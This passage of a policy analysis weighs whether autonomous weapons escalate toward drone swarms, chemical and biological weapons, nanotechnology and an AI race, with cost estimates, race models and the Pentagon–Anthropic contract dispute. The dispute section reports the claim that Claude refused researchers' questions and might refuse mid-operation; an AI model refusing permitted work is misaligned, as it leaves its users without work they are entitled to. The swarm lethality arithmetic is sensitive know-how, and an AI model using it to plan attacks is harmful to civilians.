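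Even if every nuclear-armed state made and kept the same commitment, this would address only the first of the six dangers that Maas and colleagues list. A president could keep sole control over launch and still have to decide within minutes, based on a faulty warning and while drones followed the country's submarines. Klare has proposed further agreements that would prohibit missile strikes and cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and prevent swarm attacks on missile submarines and mobile launchers. Governments might accept a rule against such attacks, but they would struggle to tell in peacetime whether a rival was preparing to break it, because a drone that looks for ordinary submarines can also look for those that carry nuclear missiles.

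## Drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, and nanotechnology

Armies could also use swarms to kill people directly, in large numbers and without threatening anyone's nuclear missiles. The escalation claim treats such swarms as one way in which automated weapons lead to worse ones. It also mentions chemical and biological attacks and nanotechnology, the engineering of structures smaller than about 100 nanometres (a human hair is at least 50,000 nanometres thick). How much these technologies have in common with a sentry gun varies a great deal:

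| Technology | Shared parts | Shared software | Shared skills and factories | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones that hunt people | Cameras, heat sensors, processors | Recognising and tracking a person | Some, though most drone makers never made guns | A machine that fires at people by itself |
| Chemical and biological weapons | None in the agent, a few in a carrier | Almost none | None | None; treaties already ban these weapons |
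| Military nanotechnology | Computer chips, small sensors | Little | Chip factories | A machine that decides to kill |

Software links sentry guns to drones more closely than parts do, since most of the parts come from the phone and car industries. Recognising a person is a border gun's hardest task and would be hard for a drone too.

### The price of a swarm

Aguirre argues that some autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction, in the sense that one person could use them to kill many people without the support of an army. A swarm of small drones that each find and kill one person might qualify, but a sentry gun at a fence doesn't, since it can only kill people who come within range.

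Aguirre imagines a drone made from a tiny aircraft, a bullet and smartphone parts, and supposes that mass production could bring its price down to $100. If half the drones fail, each death takes two drones and costs $200. He doubles this to cover delivery, which gives $400 per death. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million.

Maas and colleagues compare this with the price of nuclear weapons. An American Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million, and estimates for a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. They conclude that swarms look somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. Some governments might still find a swarm easier to get, because it needs no uranium or other closely controlled material.

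Aguirre also expects governments to be more willing to use a swarm than a nuclear bomb, because a swarm would leave buildings standing and the land habitable. The attacker could choose victims by uniform, ethnic group or face, which might ease the conscience of someone who would refuse to bomb a whole city.

### Range, shelter and scale

Bogosian doubts that a swarm could kill anything like 100,000 people. When he wrote, drones that cost $100 flew only about 100 metres, and those that flew several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At 20 km/h, drones released from a shipping container would take half an hour to spread 10 kilometres. The first explosions would warn everyone else, and if the drones waited to attack until they had spread out, people would notice them gathering. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and they would only have to stay there until the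 batteries ran out.

Cities that expected such attacks could also cover their pavements and install devices that shoot drones down. Bogosian adds that building hundreds of thousands of drones is a large industrial project, well beyond the abilities of a terrorist group.

His point about range is stronger than it first looks. Aguirre suggested that the whole swarm might fit in one 40-foot container, which holds about 67 cubic metres. To fit 200,000 drones, each could take up only a third of a litre, about as much as a large apple, and drones that small can't carry much of a battery. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, from around 2018, Turchin estimates that small drones can fly for about ten minutes and have a range of one or two kilometres. In a dense city with 20,000 people per square kilometre, about 250,000 people live within two kilometres of the container (π × 2² × 20,000).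 If one in ten is outdoors, the drones can easily reach only 25,000 people, however many drones there are.

Aguirre replied that Bogosian was speculating and had assumed that defences would improve while weapons stayed much the same. He argued that cities would have to protect every place where people gather, and that even successful protection would be expensive and leave people afraid. But he agreed that small states were much more likely than terrorist groups to carry out attacks that killed more than a thousand people. Bogosian answered that anyone who imagines better drones should imagine better defences too.

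### Evidence from the war in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine now attack individual soldiers with first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. These cost roughly $500 and can fly 10 kilometres or more, so a drone with a useful range no longer costs thousands of dollars. But they are much bigger than an apple. If each took up 10 litres, a container would hold 6,700, and 200,000 would fill 30 containers.

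They also fail more often than Aguirre assumed. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones did not reach their targets. Founders Pledge nevertheless wrote in 2026 that Ukraine's drones could kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, which it considered close to Aguirre's estimate.

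| Estimate | Price per drone | Share that succeed | Cost per death | Cost of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | $100 | 50% | $400 | $40 million |
| Aguirre's method with wartime figures | $500 | 20–40% | $2,500–5,000 | $250–500 million |
| Founders Pledge | Not given | Not given | About $1,000 | $100 million |

The $1,000 figure is rough and may leave out the pilots, their training and the drones that find targets. The middle row assumes that every drone that arrives kills someone, which overstates the attacker's success. But civilians taken by surprise would lack the jammers and trenches that soldiers at the front have. On any of these figures, a swarm that could kill 100,000 people costs less than a large warship, so price alone would not stop a government.

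The need for industrial scale wouldn't stop a state from building 200,000 drones either. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports President Putin's statement of April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year. He had reasons to exaggerate, and the total includes many unarmed drones. Still, at that rate a country could build 200,000 in less than two months. Bogosian was right that terrorists couldn't produce drones in such numbers, but states at war already do.

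Delivery remains difficult. Ukraine got around the problem of range by launching its raid on Russian bombers from lorries, but its security service took about a year and a half to prepare the raid, and each of the 117 drones had its own pilot. A swarm of 200,000 would need far more lorries, as well as software to choose the victims, because no army has that many pilots to spare.

Ukraine also offers some evidence about shelter. A UN commission of inquiry found in May 2025 that Russian drone crews had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the city of Kherson in ten months by steering small drones at people in streets and vehicles, and it called the killings crimes against humanity. The toll was a tiny fraction of 100,000, even though the crews could reach the city every day. Many residents had already left, the others learned to stay indoors, and the authorities hung nets over roads. This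 supports Bogosian's view that people adapt, although a sudden attack by a large swarm would give them no time to do so.

### Guns against swarms

Automated guns are one defence that could make a swarm less deadly. Turchin lists gun turrets as a proven solution against aircraft, but notes that they are expensive and have a short range. Suppose again that a turret needs four seconds to destroy each drone. A drone flying at 20 km/h takes three minutes to cross the last kilometre, so the turret could stop 45 drones that arrived together, but only nine if they flew at 100 km/h.

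A handful of turrets would therefore hardly matter against 200,000 drones, but they could defeat an armed group that had only 20. They would be less effective in a city, where small drones can hide behind buildings and stray bullets could hit bystanders. This makes a stadium or a power station easier to defend than a shopping street.

Aguirre wants armies to invest in defences against drone swarms, preferably purely defensive ones. A gun that shoots only at drones doesn't need software that recognises people, so it gives a maker of killer drones less to copy than a border gun does. This kind of automated gun reduces the danger of mass attacks by swarms.

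### Turchin's conditions

Turchin estimates how cheap drones would have to become before they could threaten humanity as a whole. He assumes a world of ten billion people and one drone for each. The cheapest small drones with a camera cost $30, so the fleet would cost $300 billion, excluding weapons and delivery. He assumes that a superpower might spend $100 billion, so the price would have to fall to $10 a drone. To allow for losses and delivery costs, it would have to be lower still, perhaps below $1.

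His other conditions concern technology and politics:

| Turchin's condition | Whether it holds in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An armed drone costs less than $10, perhaps less than $1 | No; the ones in Ukraine cost hundreds of dollars |
| Drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, perhaps on a larger carrier | Only large ones, which cost tens of thousands of dollars |
| Drones get through defences | Partly; small ones often do near the front, but Ukraine stops most long-range ones |
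| Superintelligent AI arrives at least several years after cheap, small machines that can steer themselves | Unknown |
| States are in intense conflict and build swarms that can kill civilians on a huge scale | There is intense conflict, but no known plan for such swarms |

The price condition is the furthest from being met. At $500 each, one drone for every person alive would cost about $4 trillion, well over what all the world's armed forces spend in a year. Turchin expected prices to fall with automated factories and larger production runs. Both armies in Ukraine have bought millions of drones, but an armed one still costs far more than $10, partly because it needs explosives, a strong motor and a radio.

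He also expected defences to lag behind because a shield costs more than the weapon it stops. This isn't always true, since Ukraine's interceptor drones cost a fraction as much as the Shaheds they destroy.

Turchin puts the chance that drone swarms alone cause human extinction at about 1 per cent. This is a guess with no calculation behind it, and it is probably too high for the next decade or so, because some of the necessary conditions have not been met so far. He thinks swarms are much more likely to add to the destruction of a world war fought with nuclear and biological weapons.

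He observed that if an army already had enough armed robots, a program to kill everyone would need only a few lines: find a human, kill the human, repeat. An attacker who broke into the army's computers, or an officer who sent the wrong command, could start it without any advanced AI. An SGR-A1 border gun that fired by itself would run much the same loop, because its software treats everyone in its zone as an enemy. The loop is far less dangerous in a gun at a guard post, because people can walk out of range.

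### Short of a global catastrophe

Maas and colleagues use a lower threshold than extinction, defining a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people in several regions within a few years. They judge that autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause one by themselves in the near future. They base this partly on production figures, such as a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Jane's that the world would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

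The war has made that forecast obsolete. With a success rate of 20 to 40 per cent, killing a million people would take 2.5 to 5 million drones, roughly two to three years of the output Putin claimed. Maas and colleagues foresaw that a confrontation between strong states might increase production quickly. Their conclusion still looks right, but it now depends more on delivery, defences and whether any government would want to use drones this way when it could use other weapons. They also cite the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks a swarm could kill as many people as the Hiroshima or Nagasaki bomb but not as many as most modern nuclear weapons.

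They add that researchers have barely studied the use of autonomous weapons for repression or genocide. A government that attacked its own people would be little hindered by the weapons' range, and could disarm its victims or forbid them to leave. Bogosian, who is otherwise not very worried about these weapons, takes this danger seriously. Soldiers and police, unlike machines, sometimes refuse to fire on crowds, and in 2018 and 2019 they helped to bring down leaders in Sudan, Armenia and Bolivia by withdrawing their support. He therefore wants a rule that autonomous weapons must never target their own country's citizens, although he thinks machines would commit fewer rapes and other atrocities that nobody ordered.

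Fixed guns, like drones, can serve this purpose. From the early 1970s to 1984, East Germany lined parts of its border fence with devices that fired metal fragments when someone touched a wire. They faced inwards to stop East Germans from leaving. The devices contained no computer, so a government does not need AI to use automatic border weapons against its own people.

### Theft, export and copying

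Armed groups could steal, buy or make autonomous weapons, and have mostly made their own from civilian drones. Islamic State dropped small bombs on troops from consumer drones in Iraq and Syria. In January 2018 a group attacked Russian bases in Syria with home-made drones. Turchin writes that 31 drones costing about $200 each caused millions of dollars of damage. Russia's defence ministry counted 13 and said it had stopped them all, seven with an air-defence system that combines missiles and rapid-firing guns. The ministry had an interest in denying damage, but its count is probably more accurate because it recovered some of the drones.

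More recent attacks have been deadlier. In August 2025 a drone attack on a police helicopter in Colombia killed at least 12 officers, and the government blamed a rebel faction. Maas and colleagues mention attacks on pipelines and airports during the war in Yemen, where the Houthi movement had help from Iran. They also worry about drone attacks on nuclear power stations and other critical sites, but note that such attacks don't seem to require autonomous weapons.

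Exports can bring more advanced weapons into civil wars. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone to identify* notes that it is unclear whether the drone was acting autonomously or under manual control, although many newspapers called this the first attack by an autonomous drone.

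Theft of military software is harder to document. Bogosian observes that rebels don't seem to use pirated copies of foreign military programs, perhaps because these work only with special hardware. But rebels may not need them, since programs that recognise people are freely available for civilian use. Aguirre thinks arms companies will sell autonomous weapons to governments that later pass them on or lose them, as has happened with other arms.

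*Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, drew 124 forecasters, who together put the chance at 38 per cent. The question resolved "no" in January 2025, according to Founders Pledge. This hardly counts against the forecasters, since they had thought "no" more likely. They have since put a 75 per cent chance on small autonomous drones killing more than 50 people outside a war before 2035. It is hard to know how much weight to give this estimate, because no such attack has happened yet and so there is no base rate.

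Bogosian writes that assassins might not bother with autonomy because steering a drone by hand is cheaper and more reliable, unless the victim has jammers. In August 2018, attackers flew explosive drones towards President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela during a speech but failed to hurt him.

The killing that most resembles the work of a sentry gun was the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in Iran in November 2020. Maas and colleagues describe how an operator more than 1,000 miles away shot him with a machine gun on a vehicle, while software corrected the aim for a signal delay of more than a second and a half. The assassination therefore used a sentry gun's main abilities, remote firing and automatic aiming. But a person gave the order to fire, and Iran blamed Israel, a state that could build such a weapon without help from terrorists.

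### Chemical and biological weapons

An automated carrier might help someone deliver a chemical or biological agent, but it wouldn't help them obtain one. Making the agent takes materials and scientific skills unrelated to cameras or aiming. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, had trained chemists and plenty of money, and its members carried the poison onto the trains themselves.

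Suppose a group has a 1 per cent chance of obtaining a chemical or biological agent, and drones would raise its chance of delivering it from 30 to 60 per cent. Drones would then double the chance of an attack, but only from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. Stopping the group from obtaining the agent would prevent the attack, whatever delivery systems it could buy. For a state that already has an agent, easier delivery is a larger part of the danger.

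Sentry guns add very little even to the delivery of chemical and biological weapons. Their special ability is to pick out and aim at one person, which a poison that spreads through the air does not require. Maas and colleagues think the danger of a drone carrying such a weapon would depend on the agent, and say research on this is still at an early stage.

The war in Ukraine provides a limited example. Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping grenades filled with riot-control gas from drones. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found this kind of gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches but did not say who had used it. Police forces around the world keep the gas, so the attacker could get it easily and needed the drone only to deliver it.

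The treaties on chemical and biological weapons already ban equipment designed to deliver them, including drones built for that purpose. But *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann, 2005) notes that the biological treaty has no inspection system, and that governments abandoned talks on one in 2001. They still haven't agreed on one. Strengthening that treaty would probably do more to address the danger from these weapons than restricting sentry guns would.

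### Gubrud's red line

Nanotechnology is the only distant, powerful technology that someone explicitly linked to the decision to let a machine fire. In 1988 Mark Gubrud was an intern at the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington group that works on arms control. He feared that ever smaller and more complex machines would lead to a runaway arms race. He recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that the federation asked him for proposals on nanotechnology arms control, and that one of his first ideas was to ban machines from deciding to kill.

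He wanted a line that the public would understand and where governments could stop a much broader competition, though he did not think guns would turn into nanotechnology. He saw lethal autonomy as "a bright red line" where states might block the race, because most people would agree that there should be no killer robots. The shooting down of Iran Air 655 that year had also persuaded him that people under pressure rely too much on complex automated systems. When he began to talk about a ban, people mostly stared at him, and military officers angrily denied that anyone would consider such weapons.

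Gubrud expected a great deal from nanotechnology, whose boldest supporters imagined molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In an early paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he contrasted nuclear explosives, which had produced a stalemate, with manufacturing by self-replicating machines. If a country could multiply its arsenal within weeks, its rivals would have a strong reason to attack before it did so.

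In *Anticipating military nanotechnology*, Altmann and Gubrud (2004) wrote about nearer possibilities, such as flying mini-robots that act as scouts and sentries, and rifles that fire small guided missiles. They warned that nanotechnology would not protect soldiers from explosives, poisons or nuclear weapons, and argued that all sides would be safer if states reliably contained the technology's more dangerous uses. They wanted a ban on autonomous killer robots, and wrote that "a human should be the decision maker when a target is to be attacked".

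Altmann proposed more detailed limits the following year. He wanted to ban all reusable uncrewed armed vehicles and aircraft, including remotely controlled ones, because an army could easily and secretly convert them to fire by themselves. He also proposed banning almost all mobile robots smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, both civilian and military. He mentioned robots that guard closed sites against intruders as a conceivable exception to the ban on armed machines, although he thought even these might raise constitutional objections. Thus Altmann, who wanted to stop the whole arms race, saw guard robots as one of its less dangerous parts.

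### The forecasts twenty years on

In *Military Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2004) expected military uses of nanotechnology within 10 to 20 years, a period that has now ended. These included much faster and smaller computers, miniature sensors, lighter and stronger materials, and autonomous systems of many sizes. The computers, the sensors and many of the autonomous systems now exist. Soldiers in several armies carry the Black Hornet, a hand-sized scouting helicopter.

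The more radical forecasts have not come true. Nobody has built a molecular assembler. Insect-sized flying robots exist in laboratories, but Turchin notes that one of the best known, the RoboBee, weighs 0.08 grams and can't carry a useful battery or computer. Altmann's proposed limits had even less success. Shops now sell millions of drones a year that his limits would have banned for being too small.

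Nanotechnology reached the battlefield mainly through computer chips, whose smallest parts were about 100 nanometres across in 2005 and are much smaller today. Phone makers paid for most of that progress. Better chips made automated guns and drones possible, but contrary to the escalation claim, sentry guns did not noticeably advance nanotechnology.

A ban on machine decisions to kill would not have slowed the chip industry either, nor would it have prevented most of the drone production in Ukraine, where people still steer most of the drones. The ban Gubrud favors would therefore probably do little to prevent a general technology race. It would work much better against the swarm that Aguirre fears, because an attacker who had to keep a person in charge of each killing would need a pilot for each of the 200,000 drones in the air at once.

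## Effects on the race to build advanced AI

Sentry guns did little to advance nanotechnology, but they use a form of AI, so an arms race in automated weapons might also affect AI in general. People who worry about this make three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that military demand speeds up AI development. The second is that military secrecy and rivalry make developers less careful. The third, about precedent, is that if governments can't agree to limit autonomous weapons, they may also fail to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

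### What a gun's software shares with general AI

The clearest case of automated gunnery advancing computer science dates from the 1940s, when the American mathematician Norbert Wiener tried to build a device to predict where a bomber would be when a shell reached it. The device never entered service, but Wiener's mathematics of prediction became part of modern signal processing. He later founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, which influenced early AI research.

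Since then, ideas have mostly passed from AI research to weapons. Engineers have long known how to compute a gun's aim, and AI researchers can learn little from the problem. Image recognition improved sharply in 2012, when a team from the University of Toronto won a contest with a neural network trained on ordinary photographs. Makers of border guns could benefit from that advance, but they had no part in it. The SGR-A1 had recognition software by 2006, but South Korea kept the project so secret that civilian researchers could hardly have learned from it.

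In their 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the software an armed ground vehicle needs to steer, find soldiers and fire at them extends methods from self-driving cars and civilian image recognition. This software also runs on modest chips. The V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in swarms, uses a small computer rated at 100 trillion operations a second. Simmons-Edler and colleagues calculate that the American export limit on AI chips was 48 times higher, but the limit multiplies operations by the number of bits in each. After adjusting for this, the limit was still at least six times higher. Companies train large language models on thousands of chips above the limit, so work on better sentry guns contributes almost nothing that they need.

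Military demand has done more to advance machines that move. In 2001 the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a third of its ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then held races for driverless vehicles, and several engineers who competed later worked on Google's self-driving car. The army missed its target, but the races helped to start a civilian industry. Military money can therefore speed up civilian AI, though in this case it paid for vehicles that navigate by themselves, an ability that fixed guns don't need.

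### The Pentagon as a customer

Bogosian wrote in 2017 that, as far as anyone could tell, no military was at the cutting edge of AI. Universities and technology companies did the best research, and armies were trying to adapt it. Universities and companies still broadly lead the research, but armies now buy directly from the leading companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the office wanted to move beyond programs that generate text and images to "agentic" AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

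The Pentagon may spend at most $800 million on the four contracts together, a small sum for these companies. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. AI would probably advance at nearly the same pace if the Pentagon bought nothing. Bogosian expected this because AGI would have so many uses that restricting it in one or two fields could hardly slow it down. He also doubted that slower progress was better, since AI might help to reduce other dangers.

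The contracts may matter more for how other governments see the companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military writers who were impressed by AlphaGo, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. These writers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, although it was a private company based in London and owned by Google's parent. A Pentagon contract makes that view more reasonable. Patell and Guest add that governments afraid of American AI might develop their own more recklessly to keep up.

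### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how such a race could make developers less careful. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

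A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If *e* is 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster. If µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The model assumes that teams reach an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

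Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives:

s = µ/(en)

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, weaker teams take bigger risks:

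s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

If everyone knows everything, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader chooses the highest safety at which overtaking doesn't pay:

s = Δ/e

In each case, *s* is 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

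Take two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. If they know nothing, *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, and there is no risk. If each knows its own capability, *s* = *x*/2, so a winner with a capability of 1 runs a 50 per cent risk. Averaged over all possible winners, the risk is one in three. If both know everything, a leader that is 0.25 ahead runs a 75 per cent risk, and the average over all possible gaps is five in twelve. The formulas give these average risks of disaster for this and three other cases:

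| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of capability µ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, these races are safer with less enmity and fewer teams. Surprisingly, they are always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, while a team that knows nothing has to plan for the average case. But more knowledge doesn't always add to the danger. In the third row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know every team's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

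### What the model leaves out

In the comments on Bogosian's essay, one reader worried that states would share less information about AI safety as AI became more important to their armies. Someone replied, citing the race model, that uncertainty about rivals makes everyone safer, and added that secrecy about warships doesn't make cruise liners less safe.

The model is too simple to support that conclusion. Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't stop, make a deal or learn safety methods from the others. The model also assumes that all teams are equally hostile to one another and know exactly how much risk they are taking. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and so to reach agreements.

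Information has the opposite effect in a newer model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which describes firms that can slow down or stop at any time and keep earning from what they have already built. Each advance adds to the risk of disaster. Competition leads firms into danger even if each can immediately see what the other is doing. They go further if this information arrives late, and if trust is low, they continue until disaster is certain. Secrecy about developers' abilities may reduce the danger in a race that nobody can leave, but secrecy about their actions makes it harder for them to stop together. Military secrecy usually covers both, so the 2013 result is a poor argument for it.

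Two other models suggest when developers might hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms may both pause while their AI is only a little more capable than safety research can handle, but they race once the gap is large. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states choosing between a complete pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to pause.

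*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from human players. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. This fits the formula for teams that know only their own capability, in which the weakest teams take the most risk. But the players had far less at stake than a company or a government would.

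Some writers think governments should race anyway, because each is better off racing no matter what its rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

None of these models includes weapons. Military rivalry would mainly raise *e* in the 2013 model, because a company or government that expects its rival to use AI against it has more to fear from losing. Swarms that threaten missile submarines could plausibly raise *e* between the United States and China, but a sentry gun on the Korean border seems unlikely to.

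### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The most direct evidence of military pressure on an AI developer is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company let the government use its model, Claude, for national security, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk.

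Hegseth had relied on two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that in August a federal court in California found his use of one to be unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking out about AI. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other. The judges held, by two votes to one, that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public statements on safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

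The Pentagon argued that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges found this fear reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

The department has since stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson confirmed in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases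 since 2018.

Other companies have loosened their rules. OpenAI lifted its general ban on military use in early 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal. Its published terms bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, but not a person's approval of every shot. OpenAI's limit could loosen if the Pentagon relaxed that directive.

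The dispute had little to do with sentry guns. A border gun has to recognise a person quickly on a small local computer, and large language models are badly suited to that. The Pentagon wanted them for other work, and Claude had reportedly already helped in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The case shows that a military customer can punish a developer for keeping a limit, and Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars. But the limits governed how customers used Claude, not how carefully Anthropic built or tested it, so the case supports the narrower claim that military demand pressures companies to give up restrictions on use.

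### Restrictions on open research

Military interest can also limit who may do AI research and who may read it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that once autonomous weapons become central to national defence, governments will treat machine learning as a defence technology and restrict the people who work on it. They note that the United States has already refused visas to some Chinese researchers and blacklisted several leading Chinese universities for work on AI weapons.

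They think such restrictions will fail, because the methods are public and the chips are ordinary. They would rather armies protect their finished weapon software and the military images used to train it. They also warn that restrictions can backfire, as when the United States expelled the Chinese rocket scientist Qian Xuesen during the early Cold War and he went on to lead China's rocket programme.

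The follow-up paper *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes pressure inside universities, including proposals to place military AI centres in American universities and China's policy of merging civilian and military research. Secret funding can limit what scientists publish and whom they may hire. The paper recommends that universities and companies disclose military funding and keep students out of classified work unless the students choose it.

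Autonomous weapons are only one cause of the visa refusals and blacklists. The US government also fears espionage, cyberattacks and losing its lead in large AI models, and would probably restrict some research even if no army wanted autonomous weapons. Qian's story shows the danger of expelling scientists, but it is a single case, and he was suspected of being a communist. Sentry guns contribute very little to these restrictions because their methods are old and widely known.

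### Military testing and reliability

Bogosian argues that military involvement could benefit AI safety because armies build sturdier equipment than civilian firms do, and no machine will face stricter safety demands than one designed to kill. Standards developed for weapons could spread to other AI. He disclosed that he was starting work on a research proposal for the US Army but said he already held these views.

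Armies don't always fix the faults they find in tests, as the Patriot shootings showed. AI software can also fail badly in conditions missing from its training or trials. For example, Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe software that learned to recognise vehicles in forests but misidentifies them in a desert. They also note that Directive 3000.09 calls for a new review after a substantial update but doesn't define "substantial", so an army could retrain a weapon's software many times without testing it again.

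A sentry gun largely avoids this problem because it always covers the same ground. Engineers can test it there in every season and learn how it performs at that post. For the same reason, their results would be of little use to engineers building a system that has to work everywhere. Civilian engineers also couldn't use the results unless they were public, and armies rarely publish their weapons' failures.

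### Weapons as a rehearsal for AGI

Aguirre argues that governments should negotiate over autonomous weapons as practice for an agreement on AGI. He says that both technologies give rivals reasons to race and keep secrets, and that the owners of a system may be unable to predict or control it. In both cases, the danger comes at first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence. An agreement on AGI would have to include the armed forces of rival powers, but the international bodies that discuss AI, such as the OECD, deliberately leave out military questions to make agreement easier. Governments therefore get no practice at negotiating over military AI, which is the hardest part.

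He thinks weapons are the easiest place to begin, because most AI researchers oppose a race to build them and the public doesn't want them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a survey in 28 countries in which 61 per cent of adults opposed fully autonomous weapons. India was the only country where a majority favoured them.

Bogosian doubts that arms control works for weapons vital to a country's security. If he is right, states that sign a treaty on weapons they could do without might still reject limits on AGI, which they may want far more.

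Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, raised other doubts. One thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from science, engineering or commerce, for which a treaty about warfare would be poorly suited. He also feared that the campaign would use up goodwill needed for later AI rules. Another said that supporters of bad regulation would lose the trust they would need when they asked for rules on AGI.

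Aguirre replied that each agreement makes the next one easier rather than using up a fixed stock of goodwill. He conceded that weapons would be a less useful precedent if AGI developed fairly slowly in private companies with little government involvement. Private companies lead the field, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that governments will be involved.

This disagreement is partly about odds. Suppose the chance of a good agreement on AGI is 20 per cent if nobody campaigns on weapons, 30 per cent after a successful weapons treaty, and 18 per cent after a failed campaign. The campaign then helps only if its chance of success is above one in six, because success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 2. Aguirre would say that failure does less harm than this, and his critics that it does more, but nobody has evidence for any of these figures.

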